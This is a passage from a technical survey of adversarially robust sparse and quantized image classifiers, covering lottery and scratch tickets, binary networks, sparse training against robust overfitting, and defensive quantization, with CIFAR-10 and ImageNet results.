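With ordinary training, these tickets learned faster than standard ones. A VGG-16 ticket reached 91.25% on CIFAR-10 in a 20-epoch schedule, while a standard winning ticket reached 88.10%. After 100 epochs, both reached about 92%.

For adversarial training, Li, Wang and colleagues first train a weakly robust network using an attack that takes little compute, prune it to find a ticket, and then train the ticket against PGD. On a large WideResNet, this cut total training time by up to 49%, including the time to find the ticket. A mask can therefore be useful for strong adversarial training even if it comes from a network that is not robust to strong attacks.

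Piras and colleagues later tested these tickets under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The table compares the tickets with dense networks that the team pruned by magnitude and then fine-tuned.

| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | 95% | 99% | VGG16, 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets of Li, Wang and colleagues | 41.31 | 39.29 | 31.37 | 39.26 | 38.27 | 31.24 |
| Magnitude pruning and fine-tuning | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |

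The tickets did better in every column, by 1.3 to 1.7 points on ResNet-18 and 3.7 to 5.8 on VGG16. This doesn't show that resetting the weights is better than keeping them, because only the tickets could have a different sparsity in each layer. The tickets also didn't meet the strict form of the hypothesis, since dense ResNet-18s in the same benchmark scored between 43.50% and 49.48%, at least two points above the ticket with 90% sparsity. Results were much less stable on SVHN, where a ResNet-18 ticket scored 43.62% at 90% sparsity but only 19.98% at 95%, although Piras and colleagues had to adapt the code to that dataset themselves.

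### The negative result on MNIST

Ye and colleagues had earlier reported that the hypothesis seemed to fail under adversarial training. They trained a wide MNIST network adversarially, then trained a narrower one that inherited its starting weights from the wide one. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. An accuracy of 11.35% again means that the network always outputs "1".

| Width of the small network | New random weights | Inherited from width 2 | From width 4 | From width 8 | From width 16 |
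|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35/11.35 | 11.35/11.35 | 11.35/11.35 | 11.35/11.35 | 11.35/11.35 |
| 2 | 11.35/11.35 | | 11.35/11.35 | 97.36/90.19 | 11.35/11.35 |
| 4 | 98.15/91.38 | | | 98.64/94.66 | 98.42/91.63 |
| 8 | 98.85/93.51 | | | | 98.96/95.49 |

Six of the ten networks with inherited weights got stuck, and Ye and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis needs more careful study in the adversarial setting. They emphasized the width-2 network that inherited its weights from a width-4 network. It scored 11.35%, while their ADMM method pruned a width-4 network to width 2 and reached 97.68/91.77.

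The other four results point the other way. All four networks were more robust than networks of the same width with new random weights, by 0.25 to 3.3 points in the cases where the randomly initialized network trained at all. Two of them (94.66% and 95.49%) also slightly beat the networks that ADMM had pruned between the same widths (94.27% and 95.44%). Another random seed could change differences this small, but they don't suggest that inherited weights are useless.

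All the failures occurred at widths 1 and 2, where new random weights also failed. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether inherited weights could prevent failure in a network too narrow for its training schedule.

The type of subnetwork probably matters too. Ye and colleagues used dense networks with fewer filters, and at width 1 the first layer has only two filters. The later studies removed individual weights from large networks, which leaves far more filters partly intact, so a whole layer is less likely to go dead. These studies also used CIFAR-10, a smaller perturbation budget (8/255 instead of 0.3) and networks with millions of weights. The disagreement is mainly about very small networks, and nobody seems to have tried to settle it by running the iterative procedure on Ye's MNIST networks with a gradually increasing attack.

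### Learning a mask for random weights

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, left out weight training altogether. They built on a 2020 finding by Ramanujan and colleagues that networks with random weights contain subnetworks with good clean accuracy. The search solves

$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta_0\odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \|m\|_0 \le (1-s)\,p ,$$

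where the random weights $\theta_0$ never change. The program learns the mask as HYDRA does, by updating a score for each weight against PGD. HYDRA searches for 20 epochs with trained weights and then fine-tunes them, whereas Fu and colleagues searched for 160 epochs with random weights and stopped there. They call the resulting subnetwork a robust scratch ticket.

Random weights can be good enough because the search can choose from so many subnetworks. A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, and there are roughly $2^{8,000,000}$ ways to keep a fifth of them. The choice of mask can therefore store a lot of information about the training images, even though every weight keeps its random value.

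Fu and colleagues tested several ways of drawing the random weights and found the most robust subnetworks when every weight in a layer had the same size and a random sign. Three common alternatives, which also draw the sizes at random, gave less robust subnetworks at every sparsity.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 reached 81.73% clean accuracy and 50.19% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. A scratch ticket at 80% sparsity lost only 2.43 points of clean accuracy and 2.08 points of robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack the loss was larger, with robust accuracy falling from 46.39% to 42.55%. A ticket from a larger network, WideResNet-32, did better. At 90% sparsity it had 60% fewer weights than the dense ResNet-18 and 1.14 points higher robust accuracy.

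On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared tickets with an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 of about the same size. They searched for the tickets' masks for 100 epochs, using a single-step attack.

| Network | Weights kept | Number of weights | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18, trained | 100% | 11.17 million | 56.25/37.09 | 50.41/25.46 |
| Ticket from ResNet-50 | 40% | 9.41 million | 53.84/35.24 | 46.36/21.99 |
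| Ticket from ResNet-101 | 25% | 10.62 million | 60.56/40.65 | 54.84/26.68 |

The ResNet-101 ticket beat the trained ResNet-18 at both budgets, while the ResNet-50 ticket lost to it. The comparison favours the tickets because it ignores running time. A ResNet-101 has many more layers, and its remaining weights are scattered among about 42 million positions, so it would take far longer per image than a ResNet-18 on ordinary hardware. A trained and pruned ResNet-101 would also be harder to beat. In the CIFAR experiments, the subnetworks that Fu and colleagues found inside adversarially trained networks were always more robust than scratch tickets with the same number of weights.

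Scratch tickets work poorly with structured pruning. When the search had to remove whole rows or kernels (the small grids of weights that make up a filter), robust accuracy fell further below the dense network's. When it had to remove whole channels, Fu and colleagues found no ticket with decent robustness. Structured pruning leaves far fewer masks to choose from, which helps to explain these results. A layer with 64 filters of 64 × 3 × 3 weights has 36,864 weights, and there are nearly $2^{36,864}$ ways to keep half of them. There are only about $2^{61}$ ways to keep half of the filters, and each filter kept consists entirely of random weights.

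Fu and colleagues also trained the weights of finished tickets. With 1% to 20% of the weights left, adversarial fine-tuning changed robust accuracy by between −0.22 and +3.52 points. When they replaced the weights with new random ones before training, the trained network was usually no more robust than the untrained ticket, at least with 5% to 20% of the weights left. The mask depends on its original random weights, as it does in a winning ticket.

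### Binary networks from random signs

In *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set every weight to +1 or −1 and learned only which weights to keep. Multiplying by such a weight means adding or subtracting the input, so the layers need no multiplications. They estimate that this saves about 32% of the operations a ResNet-34 uses to classify images, though only hardware built for scattered weights could benefit fully.

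Two changes made the search more stable. One concerns how many weights each layer keeps. With equal sparsity in every layer, small layers keep so few weights that switching one on or off changes the output a lot, and adversarial examples make this worse because they scatter the gradients more. With an equal *number* of weights in every layer, small layers may stay completely unpruned, which is a problem when their weights are random. Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose a rule in between. Layer $i$, with $n_i$ weights, keeps

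$$m_i = c\, n_i^{\,q}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1,$$

where the constant $c$ gives the required total. Equal sparsity corresponds to $q=1$ and equal numbers to $q=0$.

In a network with two layers, of 1,728 and 2,359,296 weights, and a sparsity of 99%, the small layer keeps 17 weights with $q=1$. With $q=0.5$, it keeps about 620, or 36% of its weights. The large layer then keeps 0.97% of its weights instead of 1%. The team recommends lower values of $q$ at higher sparsity.

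The other change is to add one more normalization layer after the logits to control their size. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant doesn't change any predicted class, because normalization layers cancel the constant or it scales all the logits equally. Scaling the logits does change the loss, however. Replacing the usual starting weights with ±1 multiplies the logits by $\sqrt{l(1-s)/2}$, where $l$ is the number of inputs to the last layer and $s$ is the sparsity. With 512 inputs and 80% sparsity, the factor is about seven. Large logits make the gradient vanish for correctly classified images and explode for misclassified ones. The extra layer removes the factor, and it improved results with the usual starting weights as well.

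Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran their search for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and evaluated the resulting networks with AutoAttack. They report that their networks beat earlier robust binary networks in every comparison, as well as some networks with full-precision weights. Their masks tended to remove whole kernels and channels even though the search did not require it. Fu's search failed when it had to remove whole channels from the start, so removing single weights may be an easier way to reach a partly structured mask.

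### Robust subnetworks inside non-robust networks

Robust subnetworks can be found in normally trained networks as well as in randomly initialized ones. Sehwag and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, and it had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD. They then used HYDRA with adversarial examples to find a mask that removed half the weights, and did not fine-tune the rest. The remaining subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained VGG16 had 51.9% before pruning and 51.4% after the same search.

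The reverse search, for clean accuracy in the adversarially trained VGG16, found a subnetwork with 94.1%, close to the 95.0% of the ordinarily trained network. The choice of mask can therefore largely determine whether a network with given weights is robust, at least at 50% sparsity, where the search has the most masks to choose from. The 43.5% robust accuracy was measured with a 50-step PGD attack. Other VGG16 networks from the same team lost three to four points under AutoAttack, so the 43.5% would probably fall to about 40%.

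Fu and colleagues found the same effect in ordinarily trained networks whose own robust accuracy was almost zero, but these subnetworks were less robust than those from random weights. Random noise in an image caused a large change in the output of the last convolutional layer of the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, and a small change in the adversarially trained one. Ordinary training seems to create a sensitivity to small changes that a mask can only partly remove.

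### Two re-tests with opposite rankings

The strongest claim about scratch tickets, that they nearly match trained networks, has not held up well in later tests. Piras and colleagues included the method in their benchmark and found very low robustness on CIFAR-10. Piras, Zhao and colleagues ran it again in the appendix of their S2AP paper, with a different loss function (TRADES, which penalizes differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images) and only 20 epochs of search. The table gives clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 90% sparsity.

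| Test | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, SVHN | VGG16, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of Piras and colleagues | 60.92/14.31 | 75.81/26.99 | 79.89/34.15 | 88.74/43.99 |
| Appendix of the S2AP paper | 69.32/34.42 | 23.36/13.17 | 83.65/44.07 | 34.21/18.78 |

Piras and colleagues wrote that they could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 results, falling about 15 points short. The gap was larger for ResNet-18. Fu's appendix reports 45.30% under AutoAttack, 31 points more than the benchmark found at the same sparsity. The benchmark's summary table also wrongly lists the method as never having been tested with AutoAttack.

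Both figures come from AutoAttack, so a stronger attack can't explain the gap. The benchmark's ResNet-18 also had low clean accuracy, 60.92% compared with about 79% for Fu's ticket at 80% sparsity. Attacks don't affect clean accuracy, so the search itself must have ended with a worse mask. At least one entry in Fu's table is doubtful. A WideResNet ticket at 90% sparsity loses only 0.24 points when the budget rises from 8/255 to 12/255, while the other tickets from that network lose between three and six. This looks like a misprint and doesn't affect the ResNet-18 figure.

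The low figures in the S2AP appendix are more likely due to the short search. It ran for 20 epochs, an eighth as many as Fu and colleagues used, and the VGG16 was still close to chance level on CIFAR-10. Twenty epochs are enough for HYDRA only because its scores are initialized in proportion to trained weights.

The two tests rank the architectures in opposite orders on both datasets, and search length doesn't explain why. VGG16 did much better in the benchmark and ResNet-18 did much better in the appendix, although several of the same researchers worked on both. The outcome must depend heavily on something that differed between the two set-ups, such as the loss function, the learning rate or the starting weights. Fu and colleagues kept an equal share of every layer, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues identified as a source of instability. Both re-tests did the same, so nobody has yet checked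 whether Liu and Zhao's rule for layer sizes and the extra normalization layer would make Fu's results repeatable.

The re-test in the S2AP appendix also supports part of the original claim, that robust subnetworks exist in random networks, though they score well below trained ones. With untrained weights, the ResNet-18 tickets scored between 32.66% and 34.90% across the four sparsities from 80% to 99%, and the WideResNet-28-4 tickets between 29.56% and 34.55%.

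The same paper allows a direct comparison with trained weights, which come from 100 epochs of adversarial training. The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after a 20-epoch mask search, without fine-tuning in either case.

| Sparsity | Random weights | Trained weights (HYDRA) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33.58 | 48.56 |
| 90% | 34.42 | 47.41 |
| 95% | 34.90 | 45.55 |
| 99% | 32.66 | 35.15 |

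Using trained weights instead of random ones adds 11 to 15 points of robust accuracy up to 95% sparsity, but only 2.5 points at 99%, where so few weights remain that most of what the dense network learned is gone. Fine-tuning the HYDRA network at 99% sparsity raised its robust accuracy only slightly, to 36.10%, but its clean accuracy was then 80.51%, compared with 66.19% for the scratch ticket.

### What the search saves

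A scratch ticket needs no weight training, but finding one takes about as much computation as adversarial training. With a seven-step attack, each update in either method takes eight forward and backward passes, seven for the attack and one to update the scores or weights. The score gradient is the weight gradient times the weight, so calculating it adds almost no computation. Sparsity doesn't help during the search, which needs gradients for the scores of all the weights, including those that the mask has switched off.

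Total computation therefore depends mainly on the number of epochs. Fu's search took 160 epochs, compared with 220 for all three stages of HYDRA and 400 for the binary search of Liu, Zhao and colleagues. There is stronger evidence that the tickets of Li, Wang and colleagues save training time, because their saving of up to 49% includes both the search and the training that follows it.

Scratch tickets mainly save storage, especially when a device needs several classifiers. A ResNet-18 with random signs takes about 1.4 megabytes, since each weight needs one bit, and a well-compressed mask at 80% sparsity adds about one megabyte. The same network stored densely with 32-bit weights takes about 45 megabytes. Each further task needs only another mask, because the random weights can stay the same. Fu and colleagues tested the alternative of using one adversarially trained network for several datasets,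 with a different mask for each. With 5% of the weights left, a mask in a network trained on CIFAR-10 was less robust than a scratch ticket by 1.68 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.75 points on SVHN. They also switched between tickets at random as a defence.

For a single classifier, pruning a trained network is the safer choice, since HYDRA's masks were much more robust than scratch tickets in the one direct comparison at sparsities up to 95%. Anyone who wants several small classifiers on one device could try scratch tickets, with a search of at least 160 epochs and pruning rates that differ between layers. They should run the search with several random seeds and check each mask with AutoAttack, because a new search may not match the published results.

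## Pruning during training to reduce robust overfitting

The methods so far choose a mask before or after the main training run. Some newer methods prune during adversarial training instead, partly to reduce robust overfitting, the loss of robust test accuracy late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network reached 56.8% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD. Further training kept reducing the loss on attacked training images, but robust test accuracy fell to 48.6%. Clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period.

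Robust accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network released by another team, and its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to an average of 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules also led to overfitting, and their peak robust accuracy was lower.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to find that epoch for a ResNet-18, which then scored 53.1% on the test set. Choosing the epoch on the test set gave 53.3%, only 0.2 points higher. Early stopping also removed the apparent lead of the TRADES loss over plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training with early stopping scored 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES with the same architecture and attack.

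A method that reduces robust overfitting might shrink the drop in robust test accuracy after its peak or raise the peak itself. Early stopping already avoids nearly all of the drop, so a method improves on early stopping only if it reaches a higher peak, or the same peak with a smaller network.

### RobustBird and FlyingBird

In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained sparse networks to see whether they would overfit less. Their first method, RobustBird, shortens the search for a winning ticket.

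1. The program trains the dense network on clean images, starting from random weights $\theta_0$.
2. After each epoch, it computes the mask that magnitude pruning would give and counts how many entries have changed since the previous epoch.
3. When the mask has changed little for several epochs in a row, the program fixes it.
4. It resets the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$ and trains them adversarially.

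The search for a pruning mask takes only a few epochs and seems not to need attacks. Chen and colleagues compared masks from clean training with masks from adversarial training on CIFAR-100. At 90% sparsity, after the pruned networks were adversarially trained, the clean-training masks gave 25.83% robust accuracy and the adversarial-training masks gave 25.34%, a difference within sampling error.

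FlyingBird changes the mask throughout a single adversarial training run. It starts from a random mask whose sparsity differs between layers according to a formula. Every 2,000 updates (about six epochs), it removes the active weights closest to zero and activates an equal number of inactive ones. It replaces half of the active weights at first and fewer each time after.

The inactive weights are all zero, so the program can't rank them by size. It ranks them by gradient instead. If an inactive weight has gradient $g_i$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ moves it from 0 to $-\eta g_i$ and changes the loss by about

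$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\, g_i^2 .$$

The weights with the largest gradients therefore reduce the loss fastest, at least initially.

A variant called FlyingBird+ also adjusts the total number of weights. It removes slightly more weights than it restores when the gap between training and validation accuracy has been growing, and restores slightly more when the validation loss has stopped improving. In practice the network shrinks, and a FlyingBird+ network that started at 80% sparsity needed half as many operations per image as the FlyingBird network at 80%.

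### A smaller fall, but hardly a higher peak

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured their robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. The table gives this accuracy at the best epoch, chosen on held-out images, and at the last epoch. The dense network's robust accuracy fell from 51.10% to 43.61%.

| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
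| Smaller dense network with as many weights | 49.04 → 44.18 | 46.81 → 45.48 | 45.99 → 44.55 |
| Fixed random mask, rates from the formula | 51.12 → 46.74 | 49.74 → 48.05 | 48.82 → 47.56 |
| RobustBird | 50.18 → 46.10 | 49.09 → 46.56 | 47.53 → 46.48 |
| FlyingBird | 51.62 → 46.37 | 50.97 → 48.10 | 49.62 → 48.46 |
| FlyingBird+ | 51.70 → 47.51 | 50.88 → 49.27 | 49.37 → 48.84 |

Sparsity reduced the fall in robust accuracy after its peak. The dense network lost 7.5 points, while FlyingBird lost 2.9 at 90% sparsity and 1.2 at 95%. RobustBird was less consistent on other architectures. With a VGG-16 at 80% sparsity, it lost 6.0 points, compared with 5.6 for the dense network.

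The evidence for a higher peak is weak. The best sparse peak was 0.6 points above the dense one, about the size of the sampling error. Under AutoAttack at 80% sparsity, the peaks were 47.41% for the dense network, 47.55% for FlyingBird, 47.06% for FlyingBird+ and 45.90% for RobustBird. Under PGD, the dense ResNet-18 had a higher peak than all three methods at 80% sparsity on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, though FlyingBird+ at 40% sparsity beat it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100. None of the sparse networks in the table was as robust at the end of training as the dense network was at its best epoch, so sparsity alone doesn't replace early stopping.

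The fixed random mask, a baseline for judging each method's mask, beat RobustBird in all six figures, so RobustBird's search gained nothing over a good formula for the layer rates. FlyingBird starts from the same kind of random mask, and changing it during training raised the peak by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The layer rates matter more than these changes to the mask. In a separate test of FlyingBird+, starting with equal sparsity in every layer gave a peak of 49.09%, while five sets of unequal rates gave 50.56% to 51.30%.

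Sparse training also needs fewer operations than dense training. At 90% sparsity, Chen and colleagues counted 83% fewer for RobustBird, 82% fewer for FlyingBird and 91% fewer for FlyingBird+. As with other unstructured pruning, most of this saving is available only on hardware that skips zeros. Stopping soon after the first learning-rate cut would roughly halve the number of operations for both dense and sparse training.

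### Sampling the connections

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, also keep the network sparse from the first update to the last. They build on *Deep Rewiring* (2017), an algorithm for ordinary training. Each possible connection has a fixed sign $\sigma_i$ and a trainable number $\phi_i$, which together give the weight

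$$\theta_i = \sigma_i \max(\phi_i, 0), \qquad \sigma_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

For active connections, the program repeats the update

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \eta\left(\frac{\partial \log p(\phi)}{\partial \phi_i} - \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \phi_i}\right) + \nu_i ,$$

where $p$ is a prior that favours sparse networks, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under attack and $\nu_i$ is random noise. The noise makes the program sample from the networks that fit both the prior and the training data, instead of settling on one. If a connection has $\phi_i = 0.02$ and an update lowers it by 0.03, the value becomes negative and the connection switches off. The program then switches on another connection at random, which keeps the total constant. FlyingBird would choose the replacement by its gradient.

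Özdenizci and Legenstein compared their method with two kinds of fixed mask, a random one and one that gave each layer the same number of connections as it had settled on. They concluded that a sparse network needs to rearrange its connections to train well from scratch.

Li and colleagues, the developers of TwinRep, compared connectivity sampling with HYDRA under AutoAttack, using extra images for the CIFAR-10 networks.

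| Network and dataset | Sparsity | HYDRA | Connectivity sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 51.7 | 49.8 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 42.8 | 40.2 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90% | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 99% | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 90% | 30.6 | 47.0 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 99% | 26.7 | 45.8 |

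The two methods are close on VGG-16, and HYDRA is about two points better on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. The large lead of connectivity sampling in the last two rows probably reflects a failed HYDRA run. HYDRA's 90%-sparse network scored 88.8% against a single-step gradient attack but only 30.6% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. Connectivity sampling takes less training time than HYDRA because it doesn't need a dense network first, but it can't remove whole filters. Connectivity sampling (BCS-P) also failed on VGG-16 at 99.9% sparsity in Zhao and Wressnegger's test.

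### Does a smaller network simply have less room to overfit?

Rice and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, even though a network with fewer weights may be less able to memorize its training images. When they doubled the width of their wide ResNet, its peak robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. The drop from peak to final accuracy shrank slightly, from 8.2 to 7.0 points.

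Chen and colleagues' FlyingBird results on CIFAR-10 help to reconcile these findings. The next table arranges them by the approximate number of weights left.

| Network | Sparsity | Weights left | Fall after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0% | 46 million | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 11.2 million | 7.5 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80% | 9.2 million | 8.6 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 90% | 4.6 million | 8.1 |
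| ResNet-18 | 60% | 4.5 million | 7.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 2.2 million | 5.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 1.1 million | 2.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 0.6 million | 1.2 |

Above about four million weights, the fall is roughly eight points whatever the size or sparsity, but it shrinks quickly below that. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't prevent robust overfitting, since a WideResNet with 90% of its weights missing overfits as much as a dense one. Smaller dense networks also overfit less, by 1.3 points at the size of a 90% sparse ResNet-18. In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl and colleagues (2022) reached a related conclusion by making networks wider and deeper as they became sparser, to keep capacity constant. Up to a certain sparsity, the sparse networks matched or beat the dense ones, and they attribute the robustness lost in compression to lower capacity.

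The smaller fall comes with a worse fit to the training images. Chen and colleagues report a gap between training and test robust accuracy of 38.8 points for the dense ResNet-18 and 20.1 for FlyingBird at 90% sparsity. If both figures come from the last epoch, FlyingBird's training accuracy is about 14 points lower than the dense network's and its test accuracy is 4.5 points higher, so most of the narrowing comes from lower training accuracy.

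Sparsity helps a small network reach a higher peak. At 90% sparsity, FlyingBird peaked 4.2 points above a dense network with the same number of weights, but it used nearly six times as many operations per image. A fairer comparison is between FlyingBird+ at 90% sparsity and the smaller dense network from the 80% column, which need about the same number of operations. FlyingBird+ was still 1.8 points better at the peak and 5.1 points better at the end of training.

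*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that over-parameterized networks can fit adversarial training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new images, if the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation budget meet certain conditions. The proof constructs such networks, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them. The paper also concludes that some gap between training and test robustness is unavoidable.

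### Other ways to reduce robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images. For the last row, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinary classifier to label them. The table gives robust accuracy against ten-step PGD.

| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
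|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 (chosen epoch) |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Only the extra images raised the peak substantially, by 6.5 points. With them, robust accuracy varied a lot from epoch to epoch but did not decline steadily, so choosing a good epoch still mattered. Each epoch also took twice as much computation. The penalty on the weights' absolute size tends to push them towards zero, but it lowered the peak, so encouraging sparsity in this way was worse than early stopping.

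Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, updated by $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$, with $\tau$ often around 0.995. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed a form of it in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* as a substitute for training and combining several networks, which would take far more computation. According to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), averaging significantly improves robustness on many networks and datasets, but the averaged network still overfits after the learning rate drops. Averaging also helped when extra data had already removed the overfitting, so it seems to raise peak robustness as well. Its effect on overfitting may depend strongly on the starting epoch and on $\tau$, according to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021).

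**Weight perturbation**, which S2AP adapted to importance scores, trains the network to have a low loss even when the image is attacked and the weights are changed slightly in a harmful way. One gradient step is usually enough to find that weight change, so the method adds about a tenth to the computation when the attack takes ten steps. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the original method as effective against robust overfitting but criticizes it for lacking a good rule for how large the weight change should be.

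These remedies also work in sparse networks. Chen and colleagues found that FlyingBird+ gained robustness when they combined it with weight averaging and distillation. In CIFAR-10 tests by Piras, Zhao and colleagues, S2AP, which also perturbs the weights during fine-tuning, narrowed the gap between training and test robustness of pruned ResNet-18s by 0 to 2 points.

Recent work on sparse robust networks tends to start from a trained network. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) converts a sparse, robustly trained conventional network into a spiking one, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, instead of training a very sparse spiking network from scratch. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that a network at 80% sparsity resisted attacks better than a dense one at nearly every attack strength. But the dense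 network had ordinary training, so the result is weak evidence about robust overfitting.

If the final network can be dense, early stopping with weight averaging or weight perturbation is a better choice than sparsity, and extra data helps most if the compute is available. FlyingBird makes sense when the final network has to be sparse and there is no robust dense network to prune. At 80% to 90% sparsity on a ResNet-18, it roughly matches the dense network's peak but loses three to five points by the last epoch, so it needs early stopping too.

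## Lowering numerical precision during adversarial training

Unlike pruning, quantization keeps all of a network's weights, and it works on both dense and pruned networks. Rounding the weights changes the network once, before any attack, but rounding the activations happens again for every image, so it acts directly on the attacker's perturbation and can remove or enlarge it.

### How rounding erases or enlarges a perturbation

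Two-bit quantization rounds an activation between 0 and 1 to the nearest of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If an attacker raises an activation from 0.35 to 0.37, it still rounds to 1/3, so the next layer receives the same number as it would without the attack. If the attacker raises an activation from 0.49 to 0.51, it rounds to 2/3 instead of 1/3, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 1/3, about 17 times as large.

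If the activations are spread evenly, 6% of them (0.02 divided by 1/3) cross a rounding threshold. The mean change is 6% of 1/3, which is still 0.02. The root-mean-square change, which gives large changes more weight, is

$$\sqrt{0.06 \times (1/3)^2} \approx 0.082,$$

or about four times the perturbation. For any perturbation $\delta$ smaller than the gap $\Delta$ between levels, it is $\sqrt{\delta\Delta}$, so it grows as the levels move further apart. The table shows the effect of the same perturbation of 0.02 at other bit widths.

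| Bits | Gap between levels | Activations that change level | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.004 | all | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 30% | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 6% | 0.082 |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.141 |

Because real activations are not spread evenly, rounding can reduce the total error. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images and compared the first layer's activations for the clean and perturbed versions. Rounding to three bits brought the two closer together when the perturbation budget was below about 3/255, and pushed them further apart when it was larger. We would expect this if most activations lie some way from a rounding threshold, for example because ReLU has set many of them to zero. In the 2-bit example, an activation of 0.35 stays at the same level after any increase below 0.15, but an increase of 0.16 moves it up one level,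 a change of 1/3.

### Error amplification and Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues found that the relative distance between clean and perturbed activations grew from layer to layer in a VGG-16, and grew more with fewer bits. They call this error amplification. If each of the 13 convolutional layers increased the distance by a fifth, a perturbation of 0.02 would grow to about 0.21. The activation of 0.35 would then become 0.56 and round to a different level. Rounding therefore tends to enlarge the perturbation deep in the network, even if it would have removed the same perturbation near the input.

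Defensive Quantization tries to stop this growth. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and the constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a fully connected layer, it equals the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Computing singular values at every update would take too much compute, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

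$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \left\| W_l^\top W_l - I \right\|^2 .$$

Here each column of $W_l$ holds the weights of one neuron or filter, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every column has length one and is at right angles to the others. A fully connected layer with such weights cannot increase the Euclidean distance between its inputs. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters can still increase distances up to threefold, because its patches overlap and each filter uses most input values nine times.

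Lin and colleagues trained wide ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 images, rounding only the activations. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single gradient step of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under this attack.

| Activation bits | No penalty | Penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8/39.3 | 95.9/49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7/30.2 | 95.8/51.8 |
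| 4 | 93.9/19.0 | 95.8/49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8/14.1 | 95.6/51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9/8.5 | 95.6/50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0/9.0 | 95.8/51.3 |

Without the penalty, rounding to five bits preserved clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points. The penalty added 9.8 points at full precision, and rounding added another 0.7 to 2.7. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.0003$), the networks with two to five bits were slightly worse than the full-precision network.

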